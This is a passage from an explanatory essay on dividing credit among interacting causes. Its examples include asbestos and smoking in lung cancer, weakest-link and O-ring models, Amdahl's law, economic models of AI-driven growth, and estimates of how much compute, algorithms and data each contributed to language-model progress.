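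The share also depends on the amount of exposure. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1985) gives an 87-fold risk for asbestos workers who smoked more than a pack a day, compared with a fivefold risk for those who didn't smoke. Smoking's attributable fraction is therefore about 94 per cent for the heavier smokers.

Other studies have found less interaction. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* combined 17 studies and estimated that asbestos alone multiplied the odds of lung cancer by 1.70, smoking alone by 5.65, and both by 8.70. Because lung cancer is rare, these odds ratios approximate risk ratios, and they give attributable fractions of about 80 per cent for smoking and 35 per cent for asbestos. These add up to 115 per cent instead of 170.

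*Mortality from Pleural and Lung Cancer in Railway Maintenance Workers*, for example, found that the effects of asbestos and smoking were additive. When effects are additive, there is no interaction to count twice, and the two fractions add up to less than 100 per cent.

Even when the effects of two exposures, such as asbestos and smoking, appear to add up with no interaction, some people may have needed both to become ill. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) imagine two people, one who would become ill from either exposure alone and one who would become ill only from both. Each exposure alone therefore produces one case, and both together produce two. We would see the same rates if one person were sensitive only to asbestos and the other only to smoking, so we can't always infer from a group's rates what happened to its members.

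### Who should pay for the interaction

Overlapping fractions are a problem for courts dividing compensation, because the shares can add up to more than the loss. Suppose a smoker who worked with asbestos dies of lung cancer, and a court values the loss at £100,000. If each company responsible paid its full attributable fraction, the asbestos company would owe £79,600 and the tobacco company £90,400. The total would be £170,000, or £70,000 more than the loss.

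Greenland and Robins suggest that each party should pay for the cases that needed only its own exposure, plus an agreed part of those that needed both. With Hammond and colleagues' rates, splitting the interaction equally would make the asbestos company pay about £43,700 and the tobacco company £54,500. The remaining £1,800 corresponds to the background rate. Greenland and Robins call the division of the joint cases a legal problem, not a scientific one. The fact that both exposures were necessary for those cases doesn't imply that both parties should pay equally. They report that courts at the time usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full.

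They also found that "attributable" can mean two things. Suppose 24 people exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, when we would have expected 18 without the exposure. The excess is 6 cases, or 25 per cent of the total. Perhaps the radiation caused those 6 cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or perhaps it harmed all 24 people by making them ill five years earlier, and 6 of them would otherwise have stayed well until after the 20 years were over. Both possibilities produce the same number of cases, so a larger study of the same kind could not show whether the radiation contributed to 25 per cent of the cases or to all of them.

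This matters where the law awards damages only if the exposure probably caused the illness. A court that treated the 25 per cent as the probability of causation would reject all 24 claims, even if the radiation had harmed every claimant.

### What to state with a percentage

Anyone who gives a share should state the baseline, the comparison, the scale and the rule for dividing the interaction. "Width accounts for 40 per cent of the growth" omits all four. A complete version is: "When a rectangle grows from 2 by 3 metres to 4 by 9, its width accounts for 40 per cent of the extra square metres, if we divide the interaction equally."

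Changing any of these can change the answer. If the baseline is 1 by 3 metres, width's share rises to 54.5 per cent. If we compare the original rectangle with one of 4 by 3 metres instead, width accounts for all the growth. On a logarithmic scale, width's share is 38.7 per cent. It is 60 per cent if we assign the whole interaction to width, and 20 per cent if we assign it all to the other side.

It is often worth calculating a factor's share both when it changes first and when it changes last. If a field of 50 by 40 metres becomes a metre longer and a metre wider, the extra length accounts for 44 per cent of the growth if it comes first and 45 per cent if it comes last, so the choice of rule hardly matters. For asbestos, the share ranges from 8 to 81 per cent, so a single figure would mostly reflect the choice of rule.

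Sometimes no share is necessary. To persuade asbestos workers never to start smoking, a doctor can tell them that the lung cancer death rate was 602 among those who smoked and 58 among those who didn't. She doesn't have to decide how much of the difference between 11 and 602 to attribute to each cause.

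## Find the weakest link and decide what to improve

People who want to improve a result need to know which change would help most, and the usual advice is to find the weakest link. They don't usually need to know each cause's share of the result.

If nine links in a chain can each carry 900 kilograms and the tenth only 300, the chain breaks under any load above 300 kilograms, and strengthening the other nine makes no difference. In a weakest-link model of other outcomes, the poorest factor similarly sets or strongly limits the result.

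In the strict form of the model, the result is the minimum of the factors. People also use the phrase for outcomes that are the product of their factors, and the two forms can lead to different decisions. Suppose a project depends on ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1:

| | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten factors are at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One factor falls to 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
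| That factor then rises to 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Another factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99 instead | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

When one factor drops to 0.3, the product and the minimum both fall by two-thirds, but the average hardly changes. A manager who judged the project by its average score would miss the problem.

The product and the minimum differ most when every factor is fairly good. With all ten factors at 0.9, the minimum is 0.9 but the product is 0.35. Which one is right depends on what the scores measure. If each link can carry 0.9 tonnes, the chain can carry 0.9 tonnes. If each link has a 0.9 chance of surviving a particular load, and the chances are independent, the chain has a 35 per cent chance of surviving, because all ten links have to hold.

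In each of the last two rows of the table, one factor is 0.09 higher. If the outcome is the minimum of the factors, only the gain in the weakest factor changes it. If the outcome is their product, both gains raise it, but the gain in the weakest factor raises it more, because 0.09 is 30 per cent of 0.3 and only 10 per cent of 0.9. Raising either factor by 10 per cent instead, to 0.33 or 0.99, would give a product of 0.13.

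When an outcome is the product of several factors, improving the weakest factor raises the outcome more than improving any other by the same amount. The weakest factor may also have more room to improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, a factor at 0.9 can rise by at most 11 per cent, while one at 0.3 can more than triple.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley found that some scientists publish at least fifty times as fast as others, though nobody runs a mile or talks fifty times as fast as a colleague. He suggested that the difference in publication rates might come from the way several abilities combine.

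The ecologist Brian McGill describes the model in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with any changes the journal wants. Each of these is a hurdle that the scientist has some chance of clearing. The rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight chances:

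rate ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each of the eight hurdles publishes 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much as the average scientist. Being 63 per cent better at each would produce a fiftyfold difference. Raj Laboratory's *The Shockley model of academic performance* (2014) calls this encouraging, since most people could imagine getting 50 per cent better at several things but not 25 times better at one.

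This gain has a limit if the factors are probabilities. A scientist who clears a hurdle 80 per cent of the time can't become 50 per cent better at it, because that would require a success rate of 120 per cent. The 25-fold gain is possible only if the average scientist clears each hurdle no more than two-thirds of the time, and so finishes at most 4 per cent of the papers he or she sets out to write.

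Shockley's publication figures don't prove the model either. They follow a log-normal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce that pattern, but other processes do too. Several of McGill's readers pointed out that early success brings money and attention, which make further success easier. Shockley offered another explanation, based on how ideas combine in the mind.

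McGill concludes that the eight abilities count more or less equally, and suggests that a quarter of being a productive scientist is dealing well with rejection, because two of the eight hurdles involve it. That quarter comes only from how Shockley divided his list. If he had combined submitting a paper and revising it, rejection would be one hurdle in seven. One reader thought the second item, working on the problem, contained the most steps, including getting the money and analysing the data. Listing those steps separately would also reduce rejection's share, without changing how anyone does research.

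The product does support McGill's practical advice to ask which hurdle is holding you back. A scientist who never submits papers publishes nothing, however good their ideas are. But scientists don't have to clear every hurdle themselves. The paper has to be written, but an author who writes badly can work with one who writes well. Raj Laboratory warns heads of laboratories that if neither the student nor the supervisor has the ability or time to write, nobody will write the paper.

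### Kremer's O-ring theory

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launching in record cold. The rubber seals between parts of the rocket, called O-rings, had become brittle in the cold and leaked, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which describes production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product.

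Kremer gives each worker a quality, q, which is the fraction of the product's full value that we can expect to remain after that worker's task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty, or take 5 per cent off the value of each. For a firm with n tasks and one worker on each, the formula is:

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. The product in brackets means that a firm can't make up for one careless worker by hiring two more like him, because every added task brings another chance of a mistake.

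The theory predicts that good workers will work with other good workers. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one good and one poor worker, the product of their qualities is 0.45 at each firm, for a total of 0.90. If one firm hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, the products are 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. The difference is (0.9 − 0.5)², and since a square is never negative, sorting workers by quality never reduces the total.

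Competition for staff leads to the same result. Replacing a poor worker with a good one adds 0.36 to the product if the other worker is good, but only 0.20 if the other is poor. A firm that already has a good worker can therefore pay more for a second.

Conversable Economist summarizes the theory by saying that the most fragile or least replaceable part limits the speed of a process. That describes the minimum better than Kremer's formula, in which an improvement by any worker raises output. Seeing good workers cluster together wouldn't show which form is right, because grouping them together also gives the larger total under the minimum (1.4, against 1.0 when they are mixed with weaker workers). It would be evidence against a simple sum, in which the total is 2.8 however the workers are grouped.

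### How much weight the other factors deserve

In *Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization*, the writer Elliot Temple applies the strict form of the model to ideas. He says that if an idea depends on several others and fails when any of them fails, we shouldn't average their quality. Instead, we should give approximately zero weight to everything except the weakest part. Temple credits the underlying theory to Eliyahu Goldratt, who wrote about managing factories.

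In *Principles Behind Bottlenecks*, Temple (2020) also separates a few key factors, where more is better, from a larger number of dealbreakers, which only have to be good enough and so correspond to the factors with thresholds described earlier. Someone buying a cat might want it to be as cute and as cheap as possible, but also needs it not to have rabies. A buyer who weighted each feature by its importance would give rabies an enormous weight, yet it deserves little attention because almost no cat on sale has it. A dealbreaker's importance, measured by what we would lose without it, is a poor guide to where more effort would help.

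Temple is right about chains and the cat, but not about products. In the example with one factor at 0.3 and nine at 0.9, perfecting the nine would more than double the product, from 0.12 to 0.30. Perfecting only the weak factor would raise it further, to 0.39.

One of Temple's readers made a similar objection. An argument with 100 independent steps, each 99 per cent certain, has only a 37 per cent chance of being sound. Every step is almost certain, so someone who looked only for a weak link would find nothing wrong. The argument is likely to fail because it has so many steps, and the remedy is to shorten it.

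### Liebig's law in field experiments

In farming, the strict model is known as the law of the minimum. The German chemist Justus von Liebig popularized it in the nineteenth century, but his countryman Carl Sprengel had stated it earlier. A plant's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to its needs, so adding more of the others does nothing. Textbooks often illustrate the law with a barrel made of staves of different lengths, which holds water only up to the top of the shortest one.

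Experiments can test the law. If nitrogen is the scarcest nutrient, adding nitrogen should increase growth and adding phosphorus alone should not. Adding both may increase growth further, because phosphorus can become the scarcest once the plants have enough nitrogen. But at most one of the two should increase growth when added alone.

*Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities* (Harpole et al., 2011) reviews 641 experiments in which researchers added nitrogen, phosphorus or both to plants and algae on land, in fresh water and in the sea. In more than half, the two nutrients had some kind of synergistic effect. In 28 per cent, growth either increased only when researchers added both nutrients or increased in response to each one alone.

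The 28 per cent is better evidence against the strict law than the synergy is, because we would expect some synergy under that law if phosphorus became the scarcest nutrient. Even growth that increases only when both nutrients are added could fit the law if the two were equally scarce to begin with, but it would be surprising to find that often.

These experiments measured whole communities, and the law may fail for a community even if it holds for each species. If nitrogen limits one kind of alga in a lake and phosphorus limits another, adding either nutrient makes some of the algae grow. A plant can also use a plentiful nutrient to obtain a scarce one. For example, many plants use nitrogen to make enzymes that release phosphorus from the soil. This helps even out the two shortages, so both nutrients can limit growth at once.

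So a farmer who finds the scarcest nutrient and adds only that will often do well, but will sometimes miss a gain from adding two together. The seawater experiments Browning and Moore collected suggest the same pattern.

### When the best attempt decides

In some activities the weakest part hardly matters, as the psychologist Adam Mastroianni pointed out in *Science is a strong-link problem* (2023). Music is a strong-link problem because listeners play the songs they like best, and a thousand bad songs do them little harm. Food safety, by contrast, is a weak-link problem, because one contaminated product can make people ill however good the rest are.

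Mastroianni argues that science is also a strong-link problem, because progress depends on the best discoveries and people eventually forget the poor ones. He thinks journals and funders treat it as a weak-link problem by trying to keep out bad work, which may also keep out strange ideas that would have proved to be the best.

When only one of several independent attempts has to work, each extra attempt raises the chance of success, unlike an extra link in a chain. If ten attempts each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. The reader who gave Temple the example of the 100-step argument also pointed out that fossils, genes and embryos each support the theory of evolution separately, so it would survive the loss of any one of them.

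The advice about hiring would also change if a firm's result depended only on its better worker. Putting the two good workers together would give a total of 0.9 + 0.5, or 1.4, while separating them would give 0.9 + 0.9, or 1.8. Firms would then do better by separating good workers, the opposite of Kremer's prediction that good workers end up together.

Shockley's model and Mastroianni's argument can both be right, because Shockley's model concerns a single paper, which has to clear every hurdle to be published, while Mastroianni's argument concerns science as a whole, which needs only some of its papers to be excellent. How much the weakest results matter also depends on how people use them. A doctor who chooses a dose based on one trial needs that trial to be sound, because a brilliant discovery elsewhere won't protect the patient if the trial is flawed.

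### Amdahl's law

Temple also applies the weakest-link model to slow computer programs, and advises programmers to find the slowest part and work on that. But the running time of a program is the sum of the times its parts take, so it isn't a strict minimum. A rule named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors would bring limited gains, shows how much a programmer can expect:

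speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the fraction of the running time that the programmer can shorten, and n is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes, of which 90 go on calculations that many processors can share. With ten processors the calculations take 9 minutes and the rest still takes 10, so the program takes 19 minutes and runs 5.3 times as fast. With 1,000 processors it runs 9.9 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, because 10 minutes of the work can't be shared.

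The best part to improve changes as the programmer speeds up the program. At the start, it is the calculations, which take nine-tenths of the time. After the programmer adds ten processors, the rest of the program takes longer than the calculations, and even another 990 processors would save less than 9 minutes.

### What unlimited software would do for the economy

Economists have used the same reasoning to estimate how much AI could raise a country's output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a large number of necessary tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, and examines what would happen if software became unlimited. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP).

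The answer follows from the CES formula. Raising output to the power (σ − 1)/σ turns it into a sum of one term for software and one for everything else. As fractions of the total, the terms are *s*, software's share of GDP, and 1 − *s*. When σ is below 1 this power is negative, so as software grows without limit its term shrinks to zero. That leaves 1 − *s*, and reversing the power gives

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

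When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is the limit in Amdahl's law. Unlimited software would then raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 per cent.

Charles Jones often states this result as a general rule. Jones (2026), in slides titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of it. But this is true only when σ is 0.5 and the share is small, while Jones and Tonetti's preferred value is 0.3. These are the gains for software and for a much larger group of tasks, the half of all paid work that they suppose AI might do without a body:

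| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

For software, the gain is small for any σ well below 1. For cognitive work, it could range from a fifth of GDP to more than twice GDP depending on σ, which economists find hard to measure.

The last row also shows how this model differs from Kremer's. His formula is a product, with a σ of 1, but one excellent worker still can't raise output without limit, because no worker can be better than perfect. Jones and Tonetti put no such ceiling on a task, so in their model the limit has to come from the low elasticity.

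The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so the people and machines that now produce software would be idle. In practice, many would move to other work. If all of them did, and were as productive there as those already doing it, output would rise by roughly another 2 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that σ is low. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, but the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They regard these as upper limits for σ, because the studies include the gains from giving more tasks to machines.

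When one task can't easily replace another, automation can raise the pay of people whose tasks machines can't do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. He attributes this to the other work radiologists do, which becomes more valuable when they can read scans faster.

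### How much past growth automation explains

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to ask how much past growth came from automation. They study total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In American private business it grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Their formula divides this growth in two:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

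The baseline, which includes people's own improvement at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation, is −0.1 per cent a year. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital received 35 per cent of income. Since 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.3 percentage points a year, nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

They then imagine that firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held back growth. At least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

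By another definition, automation contributed nothing. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves no money at first. All the gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new companies contribute to growth. They contribute very little if we count only their first year, but nearly everything if we count Apple and Google as new companies forever.

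Both results come from one model and one set of data, so 87 per cent and zero are consistent. The 87 per cent measures the difference in growth between the actual economy and one that stopped automating in 1950. If the freeze starts later, there is less time for growth to be lost. Freezing automation in 1987 removes 50 per cent of the growth in retail and 20 per cent in computer manufacturing.

The 87 per cent is also uncertain. It falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen without further automation. The authors had no record of which tasks machines did in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and estimate which ones machines did, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least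 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary, and *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

### Whether substitution or faster automation removes the limit

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their present trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 (13 per cent in Jones's more recent slides). Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result means that growth in the model keeps accelerating once nothing limits it.

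One objection is that tasks may replace each other more easily than a σ of 0.3 allows. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* reports estimates of how much output would rise if the number of remote workers grew a thousandfold, as it might if AI could do their jobs. With an elasticity of 10 between remote and other work, output would rise 300-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise between 1.5-fold and threefold, depending on how many people moved to other work. The high figure relies on how easily people moved their work online during the Covid pandemic. But those people were doing the same jobs from home, which is weak evidence that more office work can make up for a shortage of builders.

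Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model leaves out ways around a bottleneck. New ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. People and machines are also alternatives to each other within each task in the model. If they instead do a task together, a better machine can make the person faster at the task that limits output. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

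The blog Bayesian Investor puts more emphasis on speed, predicting robots capable of general work by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer one of the weak links. The blog also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

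That claim about the elasticity goes too far. Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar constraints to remain after 2030, and how much they limit output would still depend on how easily other inputs can replace energy. But the general point about speed fits Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines can do every task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long weak links will last, and growth figures from before 2023 can't settle that.

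Jones argues in an essay also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its harms. AI has to improve nearly every link to make an economy much richer, but an attacker needs to break only one. Someone who used AI to disable the banking system could do enormous damage even if every other industry worked normally.

### Choosing what to improve

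The weakest factor is a good place to start looking, but the best one to improve is the one that brings the largest gain for its cost. Suppose a clinic offers a vaccine to 1,000 children. Half of them come, and because the clinic's old fridges are unreliable, only 80 per cent of the doses still work. The clinic therefore protects 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 400 children. It has £10,000 to spend on one of two improvements:

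| Improvement | Attendance | Working doses | Children protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 400 |
| Send reminders | 52% | 80% | 416 |
| Buy new fridges | 50% | 96% | 480 |

Attendance is the weaker factor, but the fridges protect five times as many extra children for the same money. Because the factors multiply, the clinic has to compare percentage gains, which are 20 per cent for the fridges and 4 per cent for the reminders. If reminders could raise attendance to 65 per cent, they would be the better choice. One of McGill's readers made the same point about scientists, who may find some skills much harder to improve than others.

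After buying the fridges, the clinic should repeat the comparison. Even perfect fridges could now protect only 20 more children, so the clinic should probably look next for a better way to reach families.

In a strict minimum, the gain from improving the bottleneck can stop suddenly. Temple describes a factory that joins two parts into one product and has too few of one part. Suppose it makes lamps, and each day it can get 60 bases and 100 shades, assemble 90 lamps and sell 120. Each extra base adds a lamp until there are 90 bases. After that, more bases are useless until the factory can assemble more lamps. A manager who orders 200 bases because they are the bottleneck will waste most of the money.

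Spare capacity outside the weakest link can still be useful. Suppose two machines work one after the other, each can handle either 8 or 12 items an hour with equal probability, and there is nowhere to store items between them. Each averages 10, but together they produce 12 only when both can handle 12, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise they produce 8, so the average is 9. If the second machine could always handle 12, the average would rise to 10. This is one reason Goldratt advised against giving every stage of a factory the same capacity.

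The bottleneck explains what limits the outcome, but not what caused all of it. The shortage of bases explains why the factory makes 60 lamps a day and not 90, but those 60 lamps also depend on shades, because without shades there would be none. If the factory finds a second supplier of bases, the bottleneck moves to assembly, but the first 60 lamps still need bases as much as before.

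## Judge claims about what drove past AI progress

Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word of a text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the errors. This takes data (the text), an algorithm (the model's design and the procedure for adjusting its parameters) and compute (the amount of calculation). If any of the three is missing, there is no model. So nobody can say what share of a model's ability came from compute, just as nobody can say what share of a field's area came from its width.

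The three also limit one another. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never completely predictable. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do both.

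The team's published constants give a loss of 2.58 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Unlimited parameters alone would lower the loss to 2.23, and unlimited text alone would lower it to 2.04, but reaching the minimum of 1.69 would take both.

The formula has no term for the algorithm. A better algorithm changes the constants, but so does better text, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The formula has no term for researchers either, because they affect the loss through the algorithms they invent and the data they collect. Listing them as a fourth factor would count some of the same gains twice.

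### Measuring algorithms by the compute they save

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves, because they can't count algorithms the way they count calculations. Suppose an older method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 25. The newer method's compute-equivalent gain is 4. Multiplying a model's actual compute by this gain gives its "effective compute", the amount the older method would have needed for the same score.

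Algorithmic progress in this sense is the part of AI progress that compute doesn't explain. It includes better data, so *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress".

The gain also depends on the score we choose as the target. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that newer methods needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out that the gain would look smaller with an easier target, because the old method could reach it with a little more compute. The old method might never reach a much harder target, which would make the gain enormous. They show that the choice of target can change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold.

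### Three earlier divisions

Erdil and Besiroglu divided the improvement in image recognition since AlexNet among compute, algorithms and data. They measured improvement by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their formula, fitted to 124 programs, multiplies a term for compute by a term for data to give accuracy, and algorithmic progress can improve either term. Because the factors multiply, they used the Shapley value to assign the shares.

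Epoch AI summarized the result as roughly 45 per cent compute, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data. The shares vary a good deal between programs. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65 per cent of the improvement and compute for 35 per cent. Data's share is zero because ResNet-50 did not use more images. From AlexNet to the later ViT-H/14, algorithms and compute account for 44 per cent each and data for 12 per cent. "Data" here means the number of images, so any benefit from better images counts as algorithmic. The effect of data was also hard to estimate from so few programs without extra assumptions.

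Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, and their outcome was the loss in predicting passages from Wikipedia and news articles. They again used the Shapley value, but compared several pairs of models instead of starting from one baseline. These are the percentages of the improvement that they attribute to algorithms:

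| Starting point | Up to GPT-2 | Up to GPT-3 | Up to Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | 32.9 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| LSTM (2016) | 12.1 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Transformer (2018) | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.9 |

The rest went to larger models and more text, both of which require more compute. In the GPT-3 column, the share for algorithms falls from 24 per cent to 7 as the starting point moves forward, even though the end point is always GPT-3. Across all their pairs, Ho and colleagues report that algorithms contributed 5 to 40 per cent and compute 60 to 95. These ranges mostly reflect differences between the comparisons rather than uncertainty about one true share.

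In the same study, Ho and colleagues also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 22,000 times over nine years, while actual compute grew about a million times. The log shares of the growth in effective compute are therefore 42 per cent for algorithms and 58 per cent for compute. The share for algorithms is higher than most in the table because it is a share of effective compute, not of loss.

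Ho and colleagues warn that they got the 22,000-fold gain by extending a trend and never saw one that large in their data. Compute and algorithms also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that the method assumes all developers are equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI's review, dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

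*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measures AI progress by how long people take to complete professional tasks. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked either alone or with one of 13 language models. Tasks took about 8 per cent less time with models released a year later, and Merali attributes 56 per cent of that saving to compute and 44 per cent to algorithms.

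Merali used subtraction to split the time saved between compute and algorithms. The total saving was 0.083 a year on a logarithmic scale. Merali estimated how much time a tenfold increase in compute saved, calculated from this that the growth in compute saved 0.048 a year, and assigned the remaining 0.035 to algorithms. These figures give shares of 58 and 42 per cent, which also appear in the paper's discussion. The remainder includes the effects of better data and of anything people had learned about using the models.

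This split is very uncertain. Merali reports a p-value of about 0.31 for the effect of compute, which implies a 95 per cent interval for compute's share from below zero to more than 150 per cent. The regression also used compute in place of the release date. Newer models tend to have more compute, so some of the saving attributed to compute may have come from better methods.

The choice of outcome matters even more. When the models did the work alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised their grades by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. But people produced work of about the same quality whichever model they used. If we had asked about the quality of assisted work instead of its speed, there would have been no improvement to divide among causes.

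### Improvements that do not multiply

If algorithms improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to find the improvements and test them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. An older way of marking each word's position raised the compute needed by 44 per cent. An older method of adjusting the parameters raised it by 67 per cent, and an older way of keeping the model's internal numbers in a stable range raised it by 87 per cent.

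Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply. The tested improvements include the change from the LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. If the gains multiplied, all the improvements together should have given a 21.7-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Putting back four older components at once should have required 3.55 times as much compute, but it required only 1.33 times as much. Estimates from individual training runs instead of fitted curves are 5.9 and 2.7, which are still below the 21.7 and 3.55 expected from multiplying.

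They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Someone who judged the modern engine by this test would overestimate how much better it is than the old one.

How much a component appears to add depends on the order in which the changes are made. Replacing one component of a finished system measures what it adds after all the others are in place. If the components work better together, several of them can each appear responsible for the same gain, much as smoking and asbestos could each account for the same deaths. Shares based on the separate tests would therefore divide up a total gain of 21.7-fold, which did not occur.

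### An advantage that grows with compute

A gain of 7.9 times is far smaller than one of 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues then included other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, including a gain of 3 times from better data, but reached only 75.8 times for small models. They think most of the missing gain comes from algorithms that help large models more than small ones.

The Transformer is their main example. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as they demanded a lower loss. In their fitted curves, avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the LSTM's avoidable loss by about 14 per cent and the Transformer's by about 19 per cent. The advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, which multiplies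 it by 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

This creates a problem for anyone dividing the credit. These are approximate losses from the fitted curves, for two amounts of compute:

| | 10¹⁵ calculations | 10¹⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.82 | 4.78 |
| Transformer | 5.37 | 4.16 |

Going from the small LSTM to the large Transformer lowers the loss by 1.66. If the increase in compute comes first, it accounts for 1.04 of this, or 63 per cent. If the switch to the Transformer comes first, compute accounts for 1.21, or 73 per cent. Taking logarithms removed this dependence on order for a rectangle, but it doesn't here. With the logarithm of avoidable loss, compute's share is 56 per cent if it comes first and 78 per cent if it comes second.

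Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the scale of large models in 2023, about 10²² calculations, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |

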